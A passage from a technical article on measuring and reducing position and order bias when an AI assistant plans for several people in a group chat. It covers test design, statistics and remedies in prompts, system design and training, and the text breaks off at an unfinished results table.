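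Three people can write in six orders. With 100 cases, running each in all six orders gives 600 runs, and each person stands in each position 200 times. Three rotations (Ana–Ben–Chloe, Ben–Chloe–Ana and Chloe–Ana–Ben) would also put everyone in every position with half as many runs, but Ben would come straight after Ana whenever he isn't first. This matters because models that confuse people in a list tend to confuse neighbours. Using all six orders avoids this problem. Six people could write in 720 orders, so a tester would need to choose a balanced subset.

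The tester should vary the number of mentions and the level of detail separately from the order and from each other. In each case, the tester picks one person to make a request once or repeat it three times, in either plain or vivid words. With the six orders, this gives 24 versions of each case, or 2,400 runs. Repeating a request also lengthens the chat and can move the request's last mention closer to the end. To keep both constant, the version without repetition should have a neutral message from the same person ("Thanks, all") wherever the other version has a repeat.

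The labels on answer options can also produce what looks like an order effect. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested "System One" models, a new type that returns a choice with a probability and writes no text. On questions about rich and poor people, swapping two answer options changed 9.5% of the choices made by a model called Clef. Swapping only the options' letters, with the text left in place, changed 7.5%, so most of Clef's apparent order effect seems to have come from the letters. For another model, Laya, the figures were 28.8% and 8.7%, so position mattered more. A group test that calls people "Party A" and "Party B" in order of appearance couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of position.

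### Asking what each person needs

To separate tracking from weighing, the tester gives the model the same chat with three different endings:

| Run | What follows the chat | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A question about one person's current needs | Whether the model can find that person's requests when a question names them |
| Decision | The instruction to write the plan | Whether the plan meets the requests |
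| Reminder | An accurate list of everyone's requests, then the same instruction | Whether the plan meets them when the model doesn't have to search for them |

The question about Ben and the plan have to be in separate runs. If the model answers the question first, its answer restates his needs just before the plan, which may improve the plan.

The invented numbers below show what a tester might find. Recall is the share of requests the model can state, use is the share of those requests that the plan meets, and the service rate is the share of all requests that the plan meets.

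| Model | Person | Recall | Use | Service rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a tracking gap | First to write | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| | Second to write | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Model with a weighing gap | First to write | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| | Second to write | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The service rate is recall multiplied by use, so both models serve the second person about 14 percentage points worse.

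In practice, the tester measures recall and service in separate runs and estimates use by dividing service by recall. This assumes that a plan never meets a forgotten request by luck. If the first model met 30% of forgotten requests by luck, its service rates would be 0.87 and 0.78, and the estimates of use would be 0.92 for the first person and 0.98 for the second. The model would appear to favour the second person when it weighs their requests. Test cases should therefore use requests that a plan wouldn't meet by default.

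Low use can also hide a tracking failure, because the model may recall Ben's request when a question names him but fail to retrieve it when acting. The reminder run lists everyone's requests just before the instruction. If this closes the gap, the model had probably failed to retrieve some of them. If the gap remains, the more likely cause is how the model weighs the requests. This isn't conclusive, since Mouseli and Moayedi's small models sometimes acted wrongly even with an accurate table of the facts. The tester also has to shuffle the list, or its order could affect the result.

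### Four numbers to report

For requests that conflict, the tester should report the flip rate and the directional bias. A simple formula for the bias is

$$\frac{\text{pairs the first-placed party wins both times} - \text{pairs the second-placed party wins both times}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Among the model judges in the court cases, GPT-5-nano had a flip rate of 58% but scored only 0.03, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning had a flip rate of 22% and scored −0.18.

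A single bias score can mix these two numbers together. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out exactly how this happens in multiple-choice tests. When every option appears equally often in every position,

$$\text{std}(f) = FL \cdot \text{std}(g)$$

Here $f$ is the share of all answers that fall on each position, $FL$ is the flip rate, and $g$ is the same share for only the questions whose answer changes with the order. The standard deviation, std, measures how uneven the shares are. The formula holds because a model that chooses the same option in every order picks it once in each position, so only the flips can make the shares uneven.

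With two parties, the standard deviation is the distance from one half. Haiku's flips went to the first party 8% of the time, so its pooled score is 0.22 × 0.42, or about 0.09. GPT-5-nano's is 0.58 × 0.02, or about 0.01. GPT-5-nano's rulings depended on the order far more often than Haiku's, but someone who saw only the pooled scores would think it was the fairer judge.

The flip rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Models flipped mostly on questions where they gave their two leading options similar probabilities. Two testers could therefore report very different flip rates for the same model if one wrote closer cases.

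Averaging over both orders is a common way to cancel out the effect of position, but it can hide a complete failure. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences about a social group and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it picked out the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.00 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is close to 0.5, which looks like the result of a model with no preference. Papers should therefore report the results for each order separately.

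The other two numbers suit groups of three or more. The best-to-worst gap is the highest service rate minus the lowest, across either positions or people. The worst-party score is the lowest service rate. If the three positions have rates of 0.86, 0.72 and 0.80, the gap is 0.14 and the worst-party score is 0.72. A developer could close the gap by lowering the other two rates to 0.72, which would help nobody, and the worst-party score would show no improvement because it would stay at 0.72.

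The best-to-worst gap can't be negative, so even a perfectly fair model will show one by chance. With 600 independent outcomes per position and a true service rate of 80% for every position, the expected gap is almost 3 percentage points. To check for this, the tester can shuffle the position labels within each case thousands of times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one.

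### How often a model disagrees with itself

Some outcomes would change even if the tester ran the same prompt twice. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model gives its usual one with probability $p$. Two runs disagree if the first gives the usual answer and the second doesn't, or the other way round, so the rate of disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

Only flips beyond this noise floor are evidence of an order effect. Suttle and Lillis measured how consistently each judge decided a case when it read no arguments, which allows a rough comparison for two of their judges.

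| Judge | Gave its usual ruling, no arguments | Expected disagreement from noise | Rulings that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

GPT-5-nano changed its ruling three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but noise could account for about two thirds of GPT-5-nano's changes and a third of Sonnet's.

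The baseline is imperfect because Suttle and Lillis measured it without showing the judges any arguments. Two good arguments might make a case seem closer and increase the noise, or they might make an inconsistent judge more consistent and reduce it. The 0.97 is also an average over 15 cases, and applying the formula to an average can overstate the noise but never understate it. If Sonnet always ruled the same way in 14 of the cases and ruled each way about half the time in the other, the expected disagreement would be about 0.03, half the figure in the table.

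Repeating the full prompt unchanged gives a better baseline. This is necessary even when the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) is set to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that the most stable, a Claude Haiku model, had unstable verdicts on 0.13% of items, while the least stable, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had them on 5% to 10%.

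Low sampling temperature can distort the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. An assistant that sides with one party 60% of the time at its normal temperature might do so every time at zero, making a slight preference look absolute. The test should use the same temperature as the product and run each prompt several times.

One repeat isn't enough to establish the floor. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which examines whether shortcuts in running a model change its answers, compared three runs of the same requests. Any two runs differed on 0.74% to 1.83% of items, depending on the pair. The paper recommends at least three runs.

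The noise floor also has to be measured on the model under test. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed names, credentials or wording in descriptions of decisions such as loans and hiring. They used pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym to make a single noise estimate of about 5% for all 11 models. But five of the models changed fewer than 5% of their decisions in the main test, so the shared estimate is clearly too high for them and may hide real effects.

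A model with a low noise floor can still be unfair, since one that always picks the party listed first would repeat its verdicts perfectly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1, and was also among the most position-biased of the 16 judges.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an assistant meets 90% of requests from people who write first and 85% from people who write second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the tester needs this many independent runs for each position:

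$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A gap half as large, between 90% and 87.5%, would take about 2,500 runs per position. Many published tests are too small to detect gaps of this size, so a result of "no significant difference" is often weak evidence that no gap exists.

Testing each case in both positions reduces the number of cases needed, because comparing a case with itself removes the differences between easy and hard cases. If the request has the same outcome in both positions in 90% of cases, about 310 cases, each run twice, are enough to detect the 5-point gap.

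The 600-run design gives 600 outcomes per position for each kind of request, but they aren't independent, because the six versions of each case share its quirks. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error up to three times as wide on one reading test. The simplest solution is to average each position's service rate over the six orders of a case, then subtract the second position's rate from the first's. This gives one difference per case, and the margin of error depends on how much the 100 differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the test can reliably detect a gap of about 5.6 points, and detecting 5 points would take about 125 cases. Writing more cases usually helps more than running the same ones again.

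Three positions give three pairwise comparisons, and repetition and detail add more, so one may look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this and also calculates sample sizes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among several models that answer the same questions. The test would work equally well for comparing several positions.

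### When the model can call a tie

If Ana's and Ben's dates conflict and nobody has the final say, the model's best response may be to raise the problem with both of them. A test that forces the model to choose between them rules out that response. Allowing it makes scoring harder, as a recent study of model judges shows.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang et al., 2026) used four models to summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges compared the summaries in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick one summary, 24% to 53% of their verdicts changed with the order, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

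Which position the judges favoured depended on the layout. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it leaned towards the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the summary next to the article did better. An apparent preference for the first item in one prompt could therefore be a preference for the item next to some other piece of text. In an office chat, that text might be the instruction to write the plan, so a tester should try putting the instruction both before and after the messages.

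Zarei and colleagues then let the judges answer "Equal", which increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini had flipped on 27% of pairs without this option. With it, the model flipped on only 13%, but on another 26% it picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered "Equal", yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%, so just offering the option changed its behaviour.

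The judges were most consistent when "Equal" was combined with a step in which they first analysed each summary separately. The combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same criteria without either. Much of that consistency came from ties, which the judges called in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. We don't know whether people would also have called the tied summaries equal.

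A group test that lets the assistant raise a conflict should therefore count four outcomes for each swapped pair: the assistant favors the same person both times, favors the same position both times, raises the conflict both times, or raises it only once. In the last case, Ben gets a say in one order but not in the other.

Repeated runs in this study also show how much the noise floor matters. When Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts again, GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15% of its forced choices. Its flip rates in the same runs were 21% to 26%, so well over half of its flips could be noise. GPT-4o-mini changed under 2% of its choices but flipped on about 46% of pairs, so nearly all of its flips must come from the order.

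### Swapping only the name

A tester can also leave every message where it is and swap only the names. OpenAI researchers did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) to check whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. Using more than a million real prompts, they sent the same request under different first names and compared the answers. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

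A grader model, GPT-4o, then read pairs of answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, the reverse would, or neither would. The researchers didn't show the grader which name each answer was written for. When they did, it labeled almost any difference a stereotype, even after they swapped the names. The grader also read each pair in both orders, to cancel out the effect of order on its judgments.

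Chance can produce pairs that look biased. Suppose a chatbot suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero here. Directional bias uses the same subtraction.

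On random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the newer models. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. These rates are low, but each chat had only one user. In a group chat where two users want different things from the same plan, a preference for one user's name that is too weak to change an answer to either user alone might still decide a close conflict between them.

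### Authority, detail and biased graders

Real authority is the confound most likely to make a fair assistant look biased. If the manager usually writes first in the test cases, the assistant may be right to favor the first position. The tester should run each case without any ranks, and again with a written rule that gives one person the final say, moving that person through all the positions. In the second version, the assistant should side with that person in conflicts, whatever their position, and still grant everyone's requests that don't conflict with any others.

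Authority can also matter when no rule says it should. In Basu and Chakraborty's investment cases, changing who made a recommendation altered 23% of decisions, compared with 6% across all fields. They treat the source as irrelevant when the company's figures stay the same, but one of their examples replaces a leading bank's top analyst with an amateur's blog, and an investor might reasonably trust the analyst more. Job titles in a group test can also carry information, so changing a title is a clean test only if the case makes clear that the title has no bearing on the request.

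Unequal detail is easier to control. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first, and 57% after the researchers brought all the summaries to nearly the same length relative to the article. Asking a model for a given length isn't enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. A tester who uses a model to write the cases should therefore count the words with software. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests further checks, such as removing names and moving the key evidence next to the question.

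Requests of the same length can still differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues' control experiment, in which the model saw only one person's messages, is a good way to check for this. If the assistant often fails to provide a quiet room even when Chloe is the only person in the chat, her request is hard in itself. Rotating the requests between people stops differences in difficulty from favouring any one of them, but replacing the hardest requests will make the remaining differences between people easier to see.

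The model that grades the plans may have its own order effect. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, all eight model judges were sensitive to the order of the answers, with an average error of 31% when the researchers swapped them. If such a judge assessed whether a plan served Ana or Ben better, its bias could be mistaken for the assistant's.

Separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the plan give Ben a lockable cabinet?", mostly avoid this. The grader should see only the plan and that one request, much as the grader in the parliamentary study read only the summary when it reconstructed a speaker's position. Software can check dates and room numbers without a model.

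People should still grade a sample of answers for each comparison that matters. Eloundou and colleagues' grader had a correlation of 0.86 with human raters on gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 when it compared answers for Hispanic and white names. Even an unbiased grader's mistakes make inequality look smaller. If it gets 10% of its yes-or-no answers wrong at random, a true gap of 13.5 points between two people appears as 10.8.

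## Corrections in prompts, system design and training

A user who suspects that an assistant is overlooking Ben can change the prompt or run it again. A company that builds a product on the model can also add software around it. A developer with access to the weights can change how the model processes its input, or retrain it. The deeper remedies address causes that a prompt can't, but researchers have tested most of them on documents and quiz questions, where nobody's interests are at stake.

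| Remedy | Steps it can repair | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over several orders | Any step, but only for order effects | Multiple-choice questions, choosing between database queries |
| Written reasoning | Updating and retrieval | File handling, simulated negotiation and advice |
| A record for each person | Recording, updating and retrieval | No direct test |
| Checks outside the model | None, but they can block a bad result | Privacy tasks |
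| Order-independent processing | Recording, retrieval and sometimes weighing | Documents, judging pairs of answers |
| Shuffled data, consistency penalties, distillation | Mainly recording and retrieval | Documents, multiple-choice questions |
| A reward for each person | Weighing | Group travel planning |
| Loyalty training | Retrieval and weighing | Simulated negotiation and advice |

### Running the chat in several orders

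The simplest remedy for an order effect is to run the case in several orders and combine the results. If each party appears equally often in each position, no party gains from its position on average. For a yes-or-no decision, software can take a majority vote or average the model's probabilities. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, found that such methods consistently reduce position bias in multiple-choice tests.

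The computation required grows with the number of runs, so for larger groups a product would have to use only a sample of the orders, or rotations, which need only as many runs as there are people. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff in which a small local model can use the same computing power to run several orders or to use more precise weights.

Averaging over a few orderings of the options may leave much of a model's sensitivity to order in place. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose from eight candidate database queries, then chose again from the same eight in a different order. With the best averaging method and a tie-break, it picked the same query both times in 33% of cases, compared with about 13% for random choice.

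Six moving plans are harder to combine than votes because they can't be averaged, but the assistant could use the runs to collect requests instead. Suppose it notices Ben's request about his cabinet with probability 0.9 when he writes first, 0.6 when he is in the middle and 0.8 when he is last. If it merges the requests found in these three rotations, the list omits the cabinet only if all three runs miss it. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if their errors are independent. In practice, the runs would probably miss some of the same requests. The merged list would also include any request that a run invented, so someone or something has to check it against the chat.

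When people's interests conflict, disagreement between runs is more useful than the average. If the assistant prefers Ana's date when she writes first and Ben's when he writes first, it has no stable reason to side with either of them and should raise the conflict with both. Averaging doesn't correct a bias unrelated to order, such as a preference for Chloe's vivid paragraph.

### Reasoning about each person before acting

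Written reasoning sharply reduced rule-breaking in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-handling test. The office assistant could list each person's current requests before it starts the plan. The list takes only a few dozen words and, unlike an instruction to write a plan, prompts the model to consider Ben, because it has to write his name and then say what he needs.

The gains are less consistent when interests conflict. *Loyal Agents* tested a prompt that instructed models to work out the user's goals, and which facts to protect, before replying. In cases that contained misleading material, Qwen3-4B chose the right option 73% of the time with this prompt and 54% without it. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 84% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave away slightly more private information with the prompt than without it. Instructions on how to reason may do little for models that already reason well.

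### A separate record for each person

A list in the model's reasoning usually disappears after the reply. A product can instead keep a permanent record for each person outside the conversation, update it after every message and show it to the model before it acts. For the office move, this could work as follows:

1. Ben sends a message, and the software takes his identity from his login. Nobody can write as Ben by typing his name.
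2. The model proposes a change to the record, such as a new request, a replacement or a withdrawal. The software accepts changes only to the sender's own entries.
3. Each entry keeps a link to the original message. A replaced entry stays in the history but no longer counts as current.
4. Before the assistant writes the plan, it reads all the current entries in a random order.
5. It then goes through the entries again and marks each one as met, unmet or in conflict with another.

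After Ben's correction, part of the record would look like this:

| Person | Current request | Reason given | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | A quiet room | Interviews | |
| Ben | No move before 20 March | The accounts will take longer | 10 March |
| Ana | Old office empty by 16 March | | |
| Ben | A lockable cabinet | Client files | |

This record would prevent several of the failures that tests of other tasks suggest. If Ana withdraws her request for a quiet room, her entry changes but Chloe's stays. If Ana writes that Ben is fine with the 14th, the software stores it as a statement by Ana and asks Ben to confirm. Her four messages about the deadline become a single entry, so she gains nothing by repeating herself. The column of reasons lets the assistant think of the borrowed desk. The record doesn't settle whether Ana or Ben should give way, but it makes the conflict visible, so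 the assistant can apply a rule or ask.

No published test seems to compare an assistant that has such a record with the same assistant without one. The closest evidence is from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, where repeating the task at the end of the input restored accuracy in short inputs but not always in long ones. That is a reason to place the record directly before the instruction. Summarising each speech in a parliamentary debate separately and then by theme relies on a similar idea, and it flattened the order effect when a request for equal attention had not.

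Plain keyword search over the original messages beat most of the memory systems in GroupMemBench, so discarding the messages and keeping only a record may do more harm than good. The fifth step is there because Mouseli and Moayedi's small models sometimes acted wrongly even when given an accurate table.

### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without judgement. If the record has 20 March as Ben's earliest date, a program can flag a plan for 14 March before anyone receives it. A program can also hold the salary files and release them only to people on the list, so the model never reads them and can't leak them.

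*Loyal Agents* cites two such designs. AirGapAgent gives an agent only the data its task requires. Another system uses separate filters for incoming and outgoing messages, which reduced manipulation and leaks without lowering the quality of the work. Neither design repairs any of the four steps, since the model may be no better at telling who wants what. But outside checks could also reduce over-refusal, because the model has less reason to refuse a colleague who is entitled to a file when software decides who may see it.

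However, the model has to be given some secrets. An agent that negotiates with the removal firm needs some idea of Ana's limit. Software could store the limit and reveal only whether a given price is acceptable, but the agent would then have trouble planning its offers.

### Making the model ignore order

Two features of a transformer make the order of its input matter. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and position encodings tell the model how far apart tokens are. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) changes both without retraining the model. Its method, PINE, applies to inputs made of separate segments. The original segments were mainly documents, but they could be three people's messages:

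1. Inside each segment, the words keep their order and each token draws only on earlier ones, as usual.
2. Between segments, PINE lifts that restriction, so Ana's segment can draw on Ben's and Ben's on Ana's.
3. For each segment, the model's own attention values show how strongly it relates to each of the others.
4. PINE assigns the segments' relative positions according to these values and disregards their order in the input.

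None of these steps uses the original order of the segments, so swapping Ana's and Ben's segments doesn't change the output. When models judged pieces of reasoning, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, enough for Llama-3-70B to beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o. PINE requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed system don't have.

It also lowers accuracy on some practical tasks. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited success of such methods partly to the reassigned positions, which differ from anything the model was trained on. The paper's own version makes as few changes to the positions as possible.

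A milder approach keeps the order but rescales distances so that material in the middle seems closer. The gains are small. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, Ms-PoE, raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 60.9% to 61.3% on questions about ten documents and from 77.0% to 80.2% on looking up values in a list. It also reports that shrinking the distances makes exact copying less reliable, which is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to reproduce dates and room numbers. More targeted repairs, such as erasing a misplaced "removed" tag, require knowing where in the network the fault is.

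### Why order sometimes has to count

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* describes the ideal as stable performance under any two orders $\pi$ and $\pi'$ of the segments:

$$M(f(x_\pi), y^*) \approx M(f(x_{\pi'}), y^*)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_\pi$ is the input in order $\pi$, and $M$ scores the output against the right answer $y^*$. The same $y^*$ appears on both sides, so the definition assumes that reordering the input doesn't change the right answer.

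That assumption fails for Ben's two messages about his date, because swapping them would make 10 March the current date. A model that ignores order completely gives the same date either way, so it is wrong for at least one of the two orders.

The obvious fix is to keep all of Ben's messages in order within one segment. The model's output then doesn't depend on whether Ana or Ben comes first, but it can still depend on which of Ben's dates is newer. This works for separate lists of requests but less well for a conversation. If Ana replies "that works for me" straight after Ben's correction, putting her reply in a separate segment hides what she agreed to. The order between parties can also matter, for instance if a firm gives the last parking space to whoever asks first.

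Yoon and colleagues propose Selective Routing, which handles inputs differently depending on whether their order matters. An office chat contains both kinds of input, so a system would have to choose message by message. Putting the time and recipient in the text of each message would preserve more of the meaning, but the model would still have to use them correctly.

### Training on shuffled texts

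A model can learn a position bias from the way its developers arrange the training texts. Ma and colleagues work this out for questions about a list of documents, only one of which contains the answer. The best possible reader gives each place $j$ in the list a probability $r_j$ of holding the answer, where

$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

The first term, $\pi(j)$, is how often the answer was at place $j$ in training. In the second term, $F_1$ measures how typical the document is of documents that contain answers, and $F_{0,j}$ measures how typical it is of the wrong documents at place $j$. The constant $c$ is the same for every place.

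Search engines list the most promising results first, so wrong documents near the top look more like answers than those further down. Suppose a document is twice as typical of real answers as of the wrong documents at the top, and eight times as typical of real answers as of those at the bottom. The reader should then give it four times as much weight at the bottom as at the top. Shuffling the wrong documents and putting the answer in a random place removes this difference, because neither the chance of finding the answer in a given place nor the kind of wrong document found there then depends on position.

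A model might similarly learn to favour whoever speaks first if, in its training conversations, the manager usually spoke first and usually got their way. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B in several ways and moved the answer through a list of 20 documents:

| Training | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last | Average | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
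| None | 62.8% | 52.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct answers, search-engine order | 53.3% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 63.4% | 53.3% |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 62.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Pos2Distill | 60.4% | 54.3% | 63.7% | 57.4% | 52.7% |
| CORD | 52.9% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 58.4% | 64.7% | 73.9% | 65.3% | 58.4% |

Plain shuffling did better in the worst place than any of the more elaborate methods, including Ma and colleagues' own, though theirs doesn't need correct answers. Their method improved the average and the worst place in all six models they tried, with up to 32 billion parameters, and training Vicuna took 51 minutes on one graphics card. On these questions, it lowered the score for the first place by 4.4 points. On a separate set, the drop was 2.9 points, which could be chance, and Qwen2.5-7B improved at every place, so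 helping the middle need not hurt those who come first.

### Penalties and teachers

A developer can also penalise a model directly for answering differently when the order changes. The quantity that training reduces is then

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_\pi)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\pi'})\big)$$

$L_{task}$ measures how wrong the answers are, $D$ how far apart the model's probabilities are under the two orders, and $\lambda$ how much that gap counts. Suppose the model includes Ben's cabinet with probability 0.9 when he writes first and 0.6 when he writes second. With the usual choice of $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is

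$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

The penalty is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.9, 0.6 or 0. Only the task loss favours Ben getting his cabinet, so a developer who sets $\lambda$ too high may end up with a model that neglects everyone equally. Both orders must also keep each person's messages in sequence, or the penalty will teach the model to ignore people's corrections to their own earlier messages.

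CORD, one of the methods in the table, combines such a penalty with training on ranked documents. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains models to be consistent using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. The training questions are ones where Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, and the tests present four-option questions in all 24 orders. One of the scores counts only answers that are both consistent and correct, so a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong.

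Distillation uses the model's good answers to train it on cases it handles badly. Pos2Distill, from *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025), takes the model's response when the relevant document is in a favourable position and trains the model to respond the same way when that document is elsewhere. Ma and colleagues instead train the model to reproduce the answer it gives when it reads the relevant document alone. They also tested a version of Pos2Distill, but it sampled only one position per question, which may partly explain its weak results.

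For the office, the teacher could be the model reading only Ben's messages, and the student the same model reading the whole chat. Both would answer what Ben needs. This should improve tracking, but it would be a bad way to teach planning, because the best plan for Ben alone takes no account of Ana.

### Rewarding the average or the worst-off

Training that is meant to change how a model weighs people has to score the result for each of them and combine the scores. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would rate three moving plans out of 10 as follows:

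| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early move, no help for Ben | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 | 3 |
| Early move, borrowed desk for Ben | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8.0 | 6 |
| Late move, shared inconvenience | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

A reward equal to the average rating favours the borrowed desk or, if no desk is available, the plan that leaves Ben with a 3. A reward equal to the lowest rating always favours the late move, even when Ana and Chloe each lose two points so that Ben can gain one. It also gives the model no reason to help Ana or Chloe when nothing can be done for Ben, and someone who is never satisfied could determine every plan. Using the average to break ties would give the model a reason to help Ana and Chloe when it can't help Ben, but it wouldn't solve the other two problems.

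*Projection Optimization* (2025) writes the worst-group goal, which earlier work called MaxMin-RLHF, as

$$\max_{\text{model}}\ \min_i\ \mathbb{E}[r_i] - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for group $i$, and the last term discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The minimum applies to each group's average over many conversations. If Ana gets 10 and Ben 0 in one conversation, and the reverse happens in the next, both average 5, so the minimum is also 5 and doesn't reflect the imbalance in each conversation. Training for a shared assistant should probably use the minimum within each conversation, which would be 0 both times.

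The groups in this research are usually populations of people who rate answers. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their method learns what the groups' preferences have in common instead of building a separate reward model for each group, and it raised win rates by up to 20%.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested training rewards on planning trips for groups of travellers. They first showed that a single overall score is unreliable. One weekend trip had to suit a photographer, a person with limited mobility and someone in a hurry. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed them moved the score Gemini 3 Flash gave it from 3.5 to 5.5, although the model scored an unchanged text identically each time. Training an assistant on such scores could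 pass this order effect on to it.

The DecompR method sets each traveller's weight before evaluating any plan, giving more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. It then scores the plan for each traveller separately. In one example, a plan satisfies three travellers to degrees of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights but 0.55 with DecompR's weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, because neglecting the first traveller lowers the score much more.

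| Reward used to train Qwen3-30B | Benefit to the group | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Fixed quality criteria | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training with each ordinary reward made the plans better for the group but less fair than the untrained model's plans. This is the clearest evidence that standard training can worsen inequality between parties. DecompR improved both group benefit and fairness, though its fairness gain over the untrained model is small and disappears on the easiest trips.

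Another weakness is that the weights rise with the number and strictness of the requirements a person states, so a traveller who lists six demands gets more weight than one who mentions two. In the office, that would favour people who write long lists over people like Ben who write "cabinet pls".

Developers can also make a system prioritize the least satisfied person without retraining the model. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that builds a group statement piece by piece, searching possible continuations for wording that suits that person. This is a real multi-party task, but the method estimates each participant's satisfaction from a model of their opinion, so it depends on tracking that opinion correctly.

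### Training an agent to be loyal

Besides testing a prompt, *Loyal Agents* trained models to protect the person they represent. Its benchmark has 10,298 samples in 42 kinds of situation, from negotiating a salary to choosing insurance, and covers two kinds of failure. In exploitable information leakage, an agent tells a counterparty something that can be used against the person the agent represents. In manipulative information uptake, misleading material such as a fake review or an invented deadline changes the agent's decision.

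The training method is GRPO with a separate reward for each failure. For leakage, a second model plays the counterparty. It has never seen the principal's private facts, and it reads the agent's reply and lists what it can infer. The reward is

$$R = U - 0.5L$$

where $U$ measures how well the reply serves the principal and $L$ is the share of the protected facts that the counterparty could recover, with the more damaging facts counting for more. For manipulation, it is

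$$R = -1 + 1.5D + 0.5F$$

$D$ is 1 if the agent chooses the option that the reliable evidence supports and 0 otherwise, and $F$ measures how well that evidence supports the agent's stated reasons. A right decision earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one earns at most −0.5.

| Model | Leakage | Service to the principal | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
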